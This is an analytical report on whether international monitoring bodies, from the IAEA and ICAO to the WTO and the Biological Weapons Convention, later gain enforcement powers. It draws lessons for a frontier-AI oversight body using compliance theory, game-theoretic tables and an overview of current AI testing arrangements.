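Political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that international officials have authority of their own, because governments defer to their expertise and apparent neutrality. Officials use this authority to define problems, and how they define a problem affects which remedies seem reasonable. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, traced countries' payment crises to domestic policy. The IMF's loan conditions then spread to taxes, subsidies and banking.

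The UN's refugee agency grew in a similar way. Its original mandate covered people displaced by events before 1951. When about 200,000 people fled Hungary in 1956, the agency's legal adviser traced their flight to the communist takeover of the late 1940s, which brought them within the mandate.

In a project described in the Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics*, Geneva political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet tests whether enterprising officials are the best explanation for "mission creep". Officials may win support for a larger role by enlisting experts whose advice favours it and forming alliances with groups that would benefit from it. She examines how UNESCO, the WHO and, to a lesser extent, the UN's food agency moved into bioethics. UNESCO's declarations fit the hypothesis, but governments had to adopt them, so the texts alone cannot establish that staff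 drove the expansion.

The theory would be hard to defend if staff took up new work only after governments had ordered or paid for it. Qi Liu tested this in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, using 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations, dated between 2007 and 2024. A job posting describes what a new employee will do, and managers write it for applicants rather than for governments. Liu sorted 3,106 postings by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the rest into 27 subject categories. Liu could then measure the share of each organisation's new jobs on each subject in every quarter.

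Liu then compared these shares before and after the Paris climate negotiations of 2015, which drew attention to climate change, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew attention to AI. For each subject, the study covered organisations that had not specialised in it and used organisations whose work was remote from it as controls. The controls for AI included the UN's programme on HIV/AIDS. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as each organisation's leading state, and judged that state's interest mainly by whether it mentioned the subject more often in its speeches to the General Assembly.

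Organisations expanded where the leading state's interest had grown. Liu estimates that new staff in those organisations spent 27.5% more of their working time on climate after the Paris talks. The share of work on AI and telecommunications combined rose by 23.7 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Where the leading state's interest had not grown, Liu found no significant change.

The process also ran in reverse. In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, climate work in US-led development organisations fell by about 26 percentage points relative to those led by other states. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was about nine points, too small to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

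Liu also checked whether governments had paid for the new work. In records of 342,812 contributions that donors had reserved for particular purposes, Liu found no sign that more climate money led to more climate work a year later. In interviews, senior staff said they anticipated what their leading member would want. They sometimes misjudged it, as when a US Treasury official told the IMF in 2023 that it should not be an expert on climate, even though the Biden administration supported international climate action.

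This evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations, in which staff often move first but mostly in directions that a powerful member already favours. The climate results support it better than the AI result does. Few postings concerned AI itself, which by 2024 made up well under 1% of new work across all organisations, so the estimated rise probably came mainly from telecommunications. Also, although the United States, China and Indonesia had all mentioned AI in their speeches, Liu classed them as not prioritising it, because none favoured general cooperation on it through international organisations. That judgement is defensible, but it determines which organisations count as evidence for the theory.

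Liu measured which subjects organizations work on rather than what powers they hold, which is a larger difficulty for an AI body's founders. A development bank that hires climate economists still cannot order anyone to cut emissions. Managers can post a job without a vote of the members, but they cannot give themselves the right to enter a laboratory. If staff need a powerful member's support even to change their own work, they probably need it more to gain power over others.

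### States that gain from delegating

Governments sometimes hand over power because they expect to benefit. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues stress that states can take back the authority they delegate. They expect states to delegate more as the benefits grow, and less when states want different things or when an organisation's voting rules do not match its members' real power.

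This theory explains coercive powers more directly than the others. Hawkins and colleagues note that states have let some organisations penalise them to settle disputes or strengthen treaty commitments. A government may accept penalties against itself because it wants the same penalties to restrain others. On this theory, an AI body in which every state had one vote would struggle to gain coercive powers, because the many countries without leading developers could outvote the few with them.

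An institution can have broad authority without being independent. Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion but little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

A coercive power that an institution gained against its members' wishes would count against the theory. The European Court of Justice provides the best candidate. The Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos had challenged a customs duty, and in 1963 the court ruled in its case that companies and individuals could enforce parts of the European Economic Community's treaty in national courts. The treaty did not say so, and three of the six member governments had argued against that reading. A year later the court ruled that Community law overrides national law.

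Defenders of the theory reply that the governments could have reversed these rulings by amending the treaty. They did not, perhaps because reliable enforcement helped their exporters. But all the governments had to agree to an amendment, so a single satisfied government could have blocked one that all the others wanted. The case suggests that judges can gain coercive power through interpretation if members find it hard to act together against them. It is less encouraging for a monitoring body that lacks a court or companies with a reason to sue.

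Members that cannot reverse a change can still withdraw support. After UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States, its largest contributor, stopped paying and later left. Heldt and colleagues present this as a response to staff who had exceeded their role. But UNESCO's members approved the admission by a vote, so the United States was in dispute with a majority of governments at least as much as with the staff.

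### When one field leads to the next

The political scientist Ernst Haas developed another theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), his study of the coal and steel community. He argued that cooperation in one field creates problems that governments can solve only by cooperating in the next, a process he called spillover. For example, a common market in coal did not work well while railways charged more to carry foreign coal, so the six governments also had to deal with freight rates. Companies and trade unions began to seek help from the new institutions and to lobby for more such institutions. In 1957 the six governments signed treaties for a general common market and for joint work on atomic energy.

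Governments have often stopped spillover, which should be hard to do if the theory is right. The French parliament rejected a European army in 1954, and in 1959 ministers refused to let the High Authority set coal quotas. By the mid-1970s Haas himself described theories of regional integration as obsolescent.

The 1957 treaties also separated scope from power. The new Economic Community dealt with most of the economy, but its Commission depended more on the member governments than the High Authority did. An AI body's scope might grow in the same way. If its staff could not judge a model without knowing which chips it was trained on, members might ask them to study chip supplies as well, without giving them a right to demand records.

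### When published violations go unpunished

Monitoring can create a demand for enforcement. Before anyone checks, each government can assume, or pretend to assume, that the others are following the rules. Once a monitor publicly reports a violation, the governments that complied know that they accepted a burden the violator avoided, and their voters can ask why nothing has happened. Governments can end the embarrassment by punishing violators, but they can also do so by loosening the rules or restricting the monitor.

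Publicity does not reliably lead to penalties. Many monitors have published violations for years without gaining the power to punish them. The UN's Human Rights Committee has examined states' records since 1977 and has criticised many of them, but it still cannot penalise anyone. A government's treatment of its own citizens often does little harm to other governments, which may be why pressure to add penalties has stayed weak.

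Public borrowing in the euro area is different, because one government's debts can endanger its neighbours' banks and currency. EU governments have agreed to keep their annual deficits within 3% of national output, and the European Commission monitors compliance. Publicity about breaches by France and Germany at first led to weaker enforcement. Finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against both countries in November 2003, and governments softened the rules in 2005.

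In 2010, after Greece admitted late the previous year that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, governments gave the EU's statisticians powers to audit national figures, which they had refused to do five years earlier. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine on a euro member takes effect unless a weighted majority of governments votes to stop it. Governments widened access and strengthened the penalty only after a crisis made the violation expensive for everyone else.

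The new penalty then proved hard to use. In 2016 the Commission and the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but set their fines at zero. Yet in 2015 the EU had fined Spain about €19 million because officials had misreported the Valencia region's accounts. Governments were more willing to punish a false report than the borrowing it concealed. A monitoring body for AI might likewise find it easier to secure penalties against developers who mislead its inspectors than against those who build a dangerous model and report it honestly.

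## How often do powers grow, and how long does it take?

To estimate how often institutions gain powers, researchers have to choose a group of institutions without regard to what later happened to them, then count how many gained powers, kept the same powers, lost powers or closed. The histories of institutions that gained powers cannot, on their own, show how common such growth is.

Several political scientists have made such counts, but none measured the share of monitoring bodies that later gained power to compel or punish, which is what the founders of an AI body would want to know. Their figures cover authority in general, or survival, so they only partly answer the founders' question.

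### Authority in 76 organisations

Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, scored the formal authority of 76 international organisations for each year that the organisation existed between 1950 and 2010. Their delegation score, from 0 to 1, measures how far bodies independent of governments, such as secretariats and courts, set the agenda, take final decisions and settle disputes. Their pooling score measures how far governments decide by majority vote, and whether the results bind them without ratification at home. Both scores are averages over six kinds of decision, including admitting members, suspending them, setting the budget and making policy.

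Over periods of up to 60 years, delegation, the first measure of authority, changed in 49 of the 76 organisations and rose in 44 (58%). Pooling, the second measure, rose in 37 (just under half), fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. Many of the changes were small. The delegation score varied by a tenth of the scale or more in only 25 organisations.

Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, mostly after 1992. Hooghe and colleagues compare the recent rise in delegation to replacing occasional arbitration between states with a permanent court open to private parties and able to authorise retaliation.

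In their later book, Hooghe and colleagues checked which of 25 policy fields each organisation handled. Between their founding and 2010, general-purpose organisations, such as the EU, added 6.2 fields on average, while task-specific organisations added about one. At the average annual rates, a general-purpose organisation takes on a new field roughly every five years and a task-specific one roughly every 45. The founders of a body confined to frontier AI could therefore expect its subject to change little.

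Task-specific organisations also seem less likely to gain the authority that inspectors need. GIGA's *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017), a Hamburg research institute's briefing based on the same data, finds that they commonly decide by majority vote but are less willing to empower independent staff and courts, while general-purpose organisations do the reverse. Even in general-purpose organisations, a wider remit need not produce a stronger centre. The Loop's *When international organisations grow, power spreads* reports that power inside regional organisations dispersed as they took on more policy areas.

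Founding terms mattered a good deal for majority voting. Hooghe and colleagues find that high pooling scores mostly result from an organisation's original design, and the IAEA and ICAO are among the highest scorers. The organisations that changed most had started low. For example, the score of a body that regulates international rail transport rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. This is some encouragement for founders who can only agree on a weak start, although low scorers also have more room to rise.

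The scores are a seriously limited guide to whether inspection powers grow, because they measure who takes decisions and can miss changes in what inspectors may do. ICAO's delegation score stayed stable for the whole period, even though its members made safety audits compulsory in 1999. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with inspection. Since 1972, for example, the International Maritime Organization has treated members as accepting certain new rules unless they object in time. This raised its score but gave its staff no power to board ships.

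The sample includes the IAEA, ICAO, the WTO and the Council of Europe, which runs the European human rights system. It does not include the OPCW, the FATF or the Financial Stability Board. Hooghe and colleagues warn that their evidence comes from a single case, the American-led order after 1945, when there was no world war. The growth they found may depend on those conditions.

### Monitoring and enforcement grew less

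*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) is more directly relevant to the powers at issue because it scores monitoring and enforcement separately. It covers 34 organisations from their founding to 2013 and scores them on seven functions. Each function's score combines the organisation's independence from individual members with how far its instruments bind them. If either is absent, the score is zero. On-site inspections count as more binding than collecting states' own reports.

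Agenda setting had the highest average score, at 0.45. Enforcement averaged 0.17 and monitoring 0.14. Both grew only slightly over time, while authority to set agendas, make rules and settle disputes grew considerably. The rise in general authority therefore doesn't imply a similar rise in coercive power.

Zürn and colleagues were somewhat surprised that states seemed even more reluctant to hand over monitoring than enforcement. If that is right, monitoring may be a harder first step than its supporters assume. But the gap is small, and a score of 0.14 means something different for inspections than for sanctions.

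The sample includes only organisations that were still active in 2012, so it leaves out any that had already closed. Its three security organisations are NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. All three were in the lowest quarter for overall authority, but none is an arms inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW.

### Organisations that closed or lost powers

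Intergovernmental organisations often close. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 of them founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them closed within a decade.

These figures exaggerate how often cooperation ended. A successor replaced 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing one. The League of Nations counts as dead, for example, although the UN took over several of its functions. About a fifth of all the organisations ended without a formal successor or a merger. Member governments dissolved 58, and 48 became inactive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni generally treats an organisation as dead after ten years without activity, which can mislead because an organisation may resume later. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting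 in 1994 and started again in 2012.

Organisations with worldwide membership survived better than regional ones, and technical or scientific organisations better than other types. Security organisations and those with a narrow purpose did worse. An AI oversight body might be global, technical, narrow and concerned with security, so these patterns do not clearly predict whether it would survive.

Losing one member rarely ends an international organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, finds that an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave. Organisations tend to survive even the departure of the dominant state in their region, and many such states later return, often after reforms. An organisation can survive this way without gaining powers, because a powerful state may demand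 weaker rules as a condition of returning.

An institution can also lose a power and carry on. The Southern African Development Community set up a tribunal modelled on the European Court of Justice. After it ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, President Robert Mugabe's government organised other members to sideline and then abolish the tribunal, according to GIGA.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar reduction in inspection rights between the United States and Russia. Under START I, their first strategic arms reduction treaty, each country could keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. New START, which took effect in 2011, did not provide for permanent inspectors at missile factories. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next February, citing Western support for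 Ukraine.

### Three bodies without the expected growth

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or holding biological weapons but still provides no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, when it asked for an inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine. The Council did not agree to one.

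The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then broke it by running a large secret weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues point out that the treaty's own procedures failed to detect the programme, which defectors exposed. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered at almost the same time, and governments again began to negotiate stronger checks. From 1995 they worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories, receive routine visits and accept short-notice investigations of suspected breaches.

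In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiators needed consensus, so the talks collapsed. Members have since set up a small support office and, in 2022, a working group to look at compliance and verification again, but the Convention still has no inspectors.

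The IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention were both shown to have missed a hidden programme within about a year of each other, but only the IAEA gained wider access. It already had inspectors, laboratories and a Board that could carry out some reforms under existing agreements. The Convention had no staff to propose improvements and no inspection right that members could interpret more broadly. It also faced a biotechnology industry with commercial secrets in many ordinary laboratories. An institution that starts very weak may therefore have little to build on when a crisis comes.

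The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force. It opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna has completed about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

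The commission shares these data with the states that have signed. It cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, because that right begins only when the treaty takes effect. In 1999 the US Senate voted the treaty down, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. The network has since removed much of the technical basis for that doubt, but the Senate has not voted again. After thirty years of good monitoring, the commission can detect far more than it once could, but its legal powers have not grown.

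Leaders of the G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Despite the severity of the crisis, the Board's charter creates no legal obligations. In 2013 the Board became a legal entity under Swiss law, which let it sign contracts but not give orders to its members.

The Financial Stability Board still relies on peer review and publicity. It describes its work as coordinating national authorities and promoting the policies they agree on (Financial Stability Board, 2026). In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged governments to support the safe release of frontier AI models, and the Board said it was considering what it could do within its mandate. The lack of growth in its powers is not necessarily a failure, because national regulators can turn its recommendations into binding rules and its members may never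 have wanted it to do more.

### How long the growth took

The table below shows how long six institutions took to get their first major increase in enforcement or access. The count runs from when the institution started work or its treaty took effect to the first change that removed a general right to refuse, or gave the institution a new way to accuse or penalise states. The last two columns give another reasonable choice.

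| Institution | Start | First major increase | Years | Another choice | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | 1970: most NPT members must accept safeguards | 13 | 1997: model Additional Protocol | 40 |
| Civil aviation (ICAO) | 1947 | 1999: compulsory audits | 52 | Start the count with voluntary audits in 1996 | 3 |
| FATF | 1989 | 2000: blacklist of non-members | 11 | 2010: current black and grey lists | 21 |
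| GATT and WTO | 1948 | 1995: the loser can no longer block a ruling | 47 | Treat the WTO as a new institution | 0 |
| European Convention | 1953 | 1998: every member must accept individual complaints | 45 | 1959: a court opens for states that accept it | 6 |
| OPCW | 1997 | 2018: authority to name attackers in Syria | 21 | 2013: Security Council orders Syria to give inspectors access | 16 |

The median in the first column of years is 33. With the other choices of dates, it falls to 11 for the same institutions and histories. Much of the difference depends on whether optional powers count, such as the European court of 1959 or the Additional Protocol. A defensible set of dates can therefore support the claim that growth is slow or the claim that it is fast.

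The trade case is the hardest to classify. It can be counted as governments taking 47 years to repair a weak system, or as governments giving up on repairing it and founding a new organisation that had strong powers from its first day. Supporters of starting with either monitoring or coercion could cite it.

The table also leaves out every institution still waiting for stronger powers. By late 2026 the Biological Weapons Convention had gone 51 years without inspections, the test-ban commission 30 years without on-site access and the Financial Stability Board 17 years without a power to penalise. Statisticians can include such unfinished waits by counting each for as long as it has lasted so far. Adding these three raises the first median from 33 years to 45. The new median is no more reliable as a forecast, because it depends on which three bodies one adds, but the increase shows how much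 a list of successes can understate the delay.

The six cases show that consent-based institutions can gain stronger powers, though some took decades. Even the fastest took 11 years by the first set of dates, which is a long time for a technology that changes within months. The cases don't show how likely a new body is to gain such powers. They also don't show that starting with a weak mandate caused the later growth, because there is no comparison group of similar institutions that started with stronger powers.

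## When does monitoring work without penalties?

An oversight body that begins with monitoring may wait decades for stronger powers. How much that matters depends on why states and companies break rules. Some misread a rule or lack the means to follow it, and a monitor can help them. Others cheat because they benefit from it, so their behaviour depends on how likely the monitor is to catch them and what they would lose if caught.

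### Unclear rules and limited means

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests, and their officials then follow it as a matter of routine, because weighing the pros and cons of every rule again would take too much time. The paper concedes that nobody can measure overall compliance. It assumes that states are generally willing to comply, and defends this assumption as more useful than the opposite one.

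They offer three explanations for most apparent violations. One is that treaty language is often unclear. The GATT banned import quotas, for example, so American trade lawyers under President Nixon arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales to the United States "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether this was a violation.

Another explanation is that many governments lack staff, money or technical skill. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals it controlled. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

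The last explanation is that compliance takes time. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions by 30% has to pass laws, write regulations and change how power companies and drivers behave. An inspector who checks too early will find a breach that the government is already correcting.

If these explanations are right, a monitor can improve compliance by clarifying rules, arranging assistance and publishing what it finds. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They expect that level to be higher where other states rely heavily on the promise, as in security treaties. By the same reasoning, an AI body could tolerate late paperwork but not the secret training of a dangerous model.

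### Are treaties easy to obey?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that states choose easy treaties. They imagine a school official who counts the mistakes at concerts by two districts' orchestras. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other's, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may now be playing easier music.

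They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many cold war arms agreements were shallow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers, when the United States was building none. Their 1979 treaty would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Neither side needed much enforcement to keep promises like these.

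Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to explain why deeper treaties need stronger punishments. The countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more a country can gain by secretly keeping its tariffs up, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The only punishment available is for the injured country to abandon the agreement, either for a time or permanently. In their example, the threat of two periods without the agreement is enough to prevent cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent abandonment cannot prevent it on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general rule is that a cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating.

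Fishing agreements fit this argument. Governments often ignored the weakly enforced rules of 11 international fisheries commissions because they saw little reason to restrain their own fleets while others overfished. Rich countries were among the main violators, even though they could have afforded to monitor their catches.

Some arms treaties fit it less well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces, and neither treaty included formal penalties. Downs and colleagues largely discount these agreements because the Soviet system was collapsing and its successor would have wanted fewer weapons anyway. That explains the 1987 treaty less well, because the two countries signed it four years before the Soviet Union broke up. A treaty can also rely on penalties that it does not mention. The political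 scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped maintain some US–Soviet agreements that had no enforcement provisions.

Downs and colleagues show that a high compliance rate under easy rules is poor evidence about compliance with harder ones. If AI developers keep a promise to describe their models' known risks, as several already do, this reveals little about whether they would cancel a profitable model. The finding does not prove that monitoring fails without penalties.

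### A test on IMF members

The IMF provides a statistical test of whether monitoring works without penalties. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest on foreign debts. A government may belong to the IMF for decades before accepting, but it can never formally withdraw the promise. The IMF publishes information on members' restrictions, so outsiders can tell who is breaking the rule. It could bar violators from borrowing, but it has rarely used its formal penalties.

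*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) studied which governments accepted the IMF's Article VIII and which ones complied with it. Governments were more likely to accept it if their neighbours had. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a region's countries that had accepted it was associated with a 31% higher rate of acceptance among the others.

Neighbours also affected whether governments kept the promise. Using data from 1982 to 1995, Simmons estimated that members that had made the promise were 62 percentage points more likely to break it in regions where violations were common than in regions where they were rare. She estimated that a violation was 45 points less likely in countries with a strong rule of law than in those with a weak one. Countries borrowing from the IMF broke the promise more often, even after she allowed for economic conditions, so the loans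 do not seem to have enforced it. Simmons concluded that governments complied mainly to protect their reputation with traders and investors, who could take their business elsewhere.

She also estimated that governments that had made the promise were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments than those that had not. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, questioned whether the promise caused the difference. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. The people who choose the drug already differ from the rest, so a later difference in health may have nothing to do with the drug.

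Von Stein used Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had signed Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and the others in 76%. But much of the improvement came about four years before governments signed, when the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. IMF staff contributed to this pattern because they usually urged governments to remove their restrictions before signing.

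To separate the two effects, von Stein estimated which governments would sign, then separately estimated how signatories and non-signatories would behave. Her model allowed for influences that nobody could measure, such as how strongly a government believed in open markets. She found that the unmeasured influences that led governments to sign also made them much less likely to restrict payments. After she accounted for this, the promise itself had little effect.

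Governments might instead have removed their restrictions early because they planned to sign and wanted a good reputation when they did. Von Stein thinks this unlikely, partly because violations rose again about two years after signing. The dispute is not settled. In a 2005 reply, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins used a different method, comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that the promise had an effect.

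Neither side compared monitored countries with unmonitored ones, because IMF staff also reviewed the policies of members that had not signed. The studies therefore measure what a legal promise adds to monitoring, not what monitoring achieves by itself. Even if von Stein is right, a promise can be a useful signal. If only careful AI developers were willing to sign a strict commitment, governments would know to examine the others first.

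### When information is enough

Downs and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to what each side assumes about states' incentives. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to delay a risky model for more tests. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two situations, which game theorists call an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. They differ only in what a developer gains by releasing its model while the other waits.

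| What the developers do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both release | 2 each | 2 each |
| One releases while the other waits | 3 for the one that releases, 0 for the other | 5 for the one that releases, 0 for the other |

In the assurance game, a developer that is sure its rival will wait prefers to wait too, because it gets 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing its model. It releases only if it fears that the rival will. A monitor that can reliably confirm both are waiting removes this fear, so neither developer needs the threat of a penalty to keep waiting.

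In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival releases. If a monitor reports that the rival is waiting, the developer only learns that it can gain an advantage by releasing. Both developers release and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited.

Information can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the same parties face the choice repeatedly. A party may then cooperate because it expects the other to retaliate next time if it doesn't. Dai observes that research on international institutions since the mid-1980s has relied heavily on this repeated version, in which institutions provide information about who complied, and members use it to reciprocate or to judge one another's reputation. The institution needs no power to punish, but someone else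 must be willing to punish violators. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent if a party expects one violation to give it a lasting lead, because later retaliation would do it little harm.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which situation applies, because outsiders cannot directly observe how much a government values each outcome. The same developers may also face both situations. They might gladly share reports of security flaws once they know others will, yet still have incentives to race when they release new models.

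### A condition for compliance

Several of these points fit into one condition. A party that weighs costs against benefits will comply if

p(R + qS) ≥ G

Here G is the gain from cheating, and p is the chance that the monitor detects it. R is the loss from exposure alone, such as lost customers or retaliation by other states. S is the formal penalty, and q is the chance that someone applies it. The left side is therefore the expected loss from cheating.

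The next table uses illustrative numbers, with a gain from cheating of 10 and a loss from exposure of 15.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss from exposure alone | Penalty needed if it is certain | Penalty needed if applied half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 85 | 170 |

At a detection rate of 0.5, a cheat must stand to lose 20 if caught, because half of 20 equals the gain of 10. Exposure accounts for 15 of that loss, so a penalty that is sure to follow detection must add the other 5. At a detection rate of 0.1, the loss must be 100, so the penalty must be 85. With these numbers, monitoring alone is enough only if it catches at least two-thirds of cheats. If the gain were 20 instead of 10, monitoring alone would not be enough even if it caught every cheat.

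Rules on oil tankers show how detection and penalties can work together. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where inspectors seldom saw what crews did. Tankers discharged roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments changed their approach and required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors can check in port. Ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues use the case to defend enforcement, while their opponents use it to defend better rule design. Detection became easier at the same time as the penalty grew, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

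How much a violator loses from exposure also varies. Simmons argues that investors are more forgiving when many countries in a region break the rule, and that a government with a poor legal record has less reputation to protect. A body that relies on publicity is therefore likely to be weakest when violations are common or the violator already has a bad reputation.

The condition assumes a party that cheats keeps its gain even if caught. Early detection can remove that gain, which is one reason Chayes and Chayes expect transparency to deter cheating without sanctions. If a party loses the whole gain when caught, it will comply as long as p(R + qS) is at least (1 − p)G. At a detection rate of 0.5, the expected loss from exposure is 7.5 and the expected gain is 5, so no penalty is needed. An AI oversight body could remove the gain by finding a forbidden training run before the developer finished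 it. Detection would come too late once others had copied the model's weights, because nobody could reliably recall every copy.

An oversight body might need the power to compel access even if it never intended to fine anyone, because that access would raise the chance of detection. That chance could stay low even with full access, because AI risk is hard to measure.

The condition does not apply to a party that misunderstands a rule or cannot follow it. The countries that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol did not know how to count their chemicals, and a large fine would not have taught them.

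### Punishing on weak evidence

When detection is unlikely, only a large penalty will deter cheating, but a large penalty does serious harm if the accusation is wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI body carries out 1,000 inspections and the developer is cheating in 2% of them. Its tests catch 80% of the cheats but wrongly flag 5% of the honest developers.

Developers are cheating in 20 of the 1,000 inspections, and the tests catch 16 of them. The tests also flag 49 of the 980 inspections in which developers are honest, so only 16 of the 65 flagged cases, about a quarter, involve a guilty developer. A body that punished every flagged developer would punish about three innocent developers for each guilty one, even though each test sounds fairly accurate.

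False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest developers may be exposed too, which reduces the extra risk from cheating. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, cheating raises the chance of exposure by 75 percentage points. If exposure causes a loss of 15, whether or not the accusation is true, the expected extra loss from cheating is 11.25, still more than the gain of 10. If the tests wrongly flagged 20% of honest developers, the expected extra loss would fall to 9, less than the gain from cheating.

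A second test can greatly reduce the number of false accusations. If the body checked the 65 flagged cases again with an independent test of the same accuracy, it would flag about 13 of the 16 cheats and only two or three of the 49 honest developers. About 84% of those flagged twice would be guilty. This improvement depends on the second test not repeating the first one's mistakes. The body would also miss about seven of the original 20 cheats instead of four.

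The United States faced a similar problem of doubtful evidence during the cold war. Starting with Reagan, presidents sent Congress reports alleging many Soviet violations of arms treaties. Chayes and Chayes consider nearly all of these accusations debatable, often because the treaty language was ambiguous. The main exception was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one was about 700 km from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia.

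The Soviet government claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States stayed in the treaty, which kept the limits on missile defences in force, and raised the matter repeatedly over several years until the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had linked the radar to progress on new arms agreements, so the Soviet Union stood to lose that progress as well as its reputation.

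## What powers do AI oversight bodies hold now?

A monitor's ability to deter cheating depends on how much it can see and what happens to developers that refuse to show it more. Most bodies that now oversee frontier AI see only what developers agree to share, and refusing has no legal consequence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access, and to fine companies that withhold them. The US government has no such general power, yet in June 2026 it took two leading models offline worldwide with a single letter.

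### Testing by agreement

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A company can legally refuse this access. It can still be substantial when granted. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that AISI, the US government, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

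The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, let it test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May 2026, which extended coverage to more of them.

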